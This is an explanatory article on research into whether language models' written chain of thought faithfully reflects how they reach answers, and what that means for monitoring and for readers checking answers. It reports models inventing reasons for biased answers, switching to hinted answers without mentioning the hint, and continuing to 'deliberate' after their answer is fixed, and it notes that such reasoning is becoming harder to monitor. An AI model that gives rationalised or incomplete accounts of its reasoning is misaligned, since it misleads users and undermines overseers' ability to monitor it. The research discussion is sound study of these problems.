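The river is in India and Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first in 198 of 200 attempts, but it also answered no to the second in 126 of 200. It correctly compared the hemispheres in one response to the first question, but in one response to the second it argued that the places are so far apart that neither is meaningfully south of the other.

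The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Reasoning models generally did well, though Claude did slightly worse with a larger thinking budget. It invented reasons for answers to some questions that it had declined to answer with the smaller budget.

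Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards an answer and then find reasons for it. They acknowledge that the wording of a question could instead affect which facts a model recalls. Using probes, they detected part of the bias before the reasoning began, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

A reader who sees only one of the two responses can't tell that they are inconsistent, but can often still catch the bad argument. For example, some models gave the same film different release dates in the two responses, and anyone could look up the date. On hard mathematics problems, the researchers also found correct answers that depended on a step the same model called illogical when asked about it separately, so a reader who checked only the answer would have accepted an invalid proof.

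### When ignoring a bad step is right

Users would often want a model to keep its answer after someone plants an error in its reasoning. Cox and colleagues imagine a model answering a question so easy that it needs no reasoning, but with a mistake in its scratchpad. The model can give the right answer or the wrong one that the scratchpad implies. The right answer is presumably better, although it makes the reasoning text unfaithful.

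The experimenter created the mismatch between the text and the answer by planting a false step. Because the model didn't write that step, it isn't evidence that the model misdescribed its own reasoning. Showing deception would require evidence that the model gives a false account in order to mislead, and a model's failure to respond to a planted error doesn't show that.

Experiments with planted errors partly support this defence. For example, the distilled reasoning models that Phan and colleagues tested would have been less accurate if they had followed the wrong conclusions in their thinking. However, bypassing the written reasoning helps only if the model has a better answer. Cox and colleagues note that when the model's initial belief is wrong, the same habit leads it to invent premises and draw unsupported conclusions.

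The defence is also weaker when the model made the mistake itself. Barez and colleagues describe a solution that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the correction. This needn't be deception either, but the error stays in the written argument, and a reader who used the 16 in another calculation would get a wrong result.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

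Much of the distrust of written reasoning comes from tests with hints. The prompt might include the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, the test counts its reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) repeated this test with three small models, and at least 80% of the switched answers counted as unfaithful.

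They argue that many of these texts are only incomplete, because a model's computation is spread over many parts at once and a short written account has to leave some of it out. In many of their tests, replacing the supposedly unfaithful reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had some influence. They also found that an unmentioned hint could affect the answer partly by changing the reasoning the model wrote, which means that incomplete reasoning can still help cause the answer.

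Their other evidence is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here n is the number of responses that followed the hint, c is the number of those that mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Gemma 3 4B scored nearly 0.9 for 16 responses when the hint was the professor's opinion. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would score about the same (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89). The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but that is little help to a user who reads one response.

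More samples also made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, this looks more like unfaithfulness than incompleteness. They suggest models treat a person's opinion as more worth acknowledging than the other hints.

Written reasoning can be true and still leave out what decided the answer. A reader who doesn't know about the professor will give the stated reasons too much weight.

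Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, yet they estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models. The evidence supports the claim that it is insufficient, since models given hints or reversed questions wrote plausible reasoning that left out an apparent influence on their answers. Written reasoning is unnecessary in principle because researchers could explain an answer by tracing the model's computation directly, but the internal tests described above cover much narrower questions, such as whether a probe can predict a yes or a no.

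Barez and colleagues' test of whether a statement is causally relevant seems too strict. They consider a statement irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. If a model openly corrected the reversed statement, the test would count the original as irrelevant, however much the model had relied on it. They still want people to use written reasoning for communication, including expert checking and debugging, but to add causal tests before treating it as an explanation.

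### A dilemma for monitoring

Jia and Mu found that models copy more errors on harder questions, which they see as a structural problem for monitoring. The model ignores its written steps on easy questions, so a monitor can't use them to judge the answer. On hard questions, it follows a wrong step, and the error takes effect before a monitor can intervene.

Tests of much larger models provide further evidence of the difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B partway through their reasoning. They used three methods: a probe, a prompt that forced an immediate answer, and another language model that read the text. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the text revealed the answer. On the harder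 GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

The researchers measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the reader rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120B, the results on the two benchmarks were closer, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

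The model matters as well as the difficulty. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on the task. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the gap between the model's output score for the right answer and its score for the closest alternative. On one set of logic problems, corrupting a step reduced this gap by 84% for Llama 3.1 8B but increased it by 52% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers also removed the text after the corrupted step, so some of the change may come from the missing steps.

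Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* that the settings where written reasoning helped most were often those where it tracked the timing of the answer least well. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing as if it were still deliberating after its answer had stabilised. These findings are compatible with the other results, because a model can need its reasoning to reach an answer and then keep writing long after reaching it.

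The dilemma is less serious for someone who reads a finished solution. On an easy question, the steps can prove the answer whether or not the model needed them. On a hard question, the reader can check the steps before using the answer, and any error the model wrote down and followed will be in the text. Jia and Mu agree that a monitor could catch such errors if it acted before the model committed to an answer. Timing matters most for agents, which may act on a wrong step immediately. For human readers, the greater difficulty is that errors on hard questions are harder to spot.

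Monitoring may become harder in any case. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

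### Checking an answer

A reader can check an answer by judging the written reasoning as they would a stranger's argument. If the premises are true and every step follows, the conclusion holds, however the model arrived at it. The reader also needs to check that the stated answer matches the steps, since it may not. These checks are still necessary when models show high recovery rates after planted errors, because models recover less often from their own mistakes.

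If a step is wrong, the argument doesn't support the answer, though the answer may still be right. To check it, the reader needs a corrected argument or an independent calculation. A right answer doesn't show that the method is sound either, since adding without carrying still gives the right total when no carry is needed.

When a model's answer is a judgement, checking its argument is not enough, because the reasons it gives may all be true and still leave out what decided the answer. If a model prefers one of two job applicants and gives plausible reasons, the employer could swap the order of the applications and ask again in a new conversation, preferably several times. If the model consistently prefers whichever applicant comes first, the stated reasons did not decide the outcome. If it keeps choosing the same person, the order probably wasn't decisive, but the model could still be responding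 to something in the application that it never mentions.
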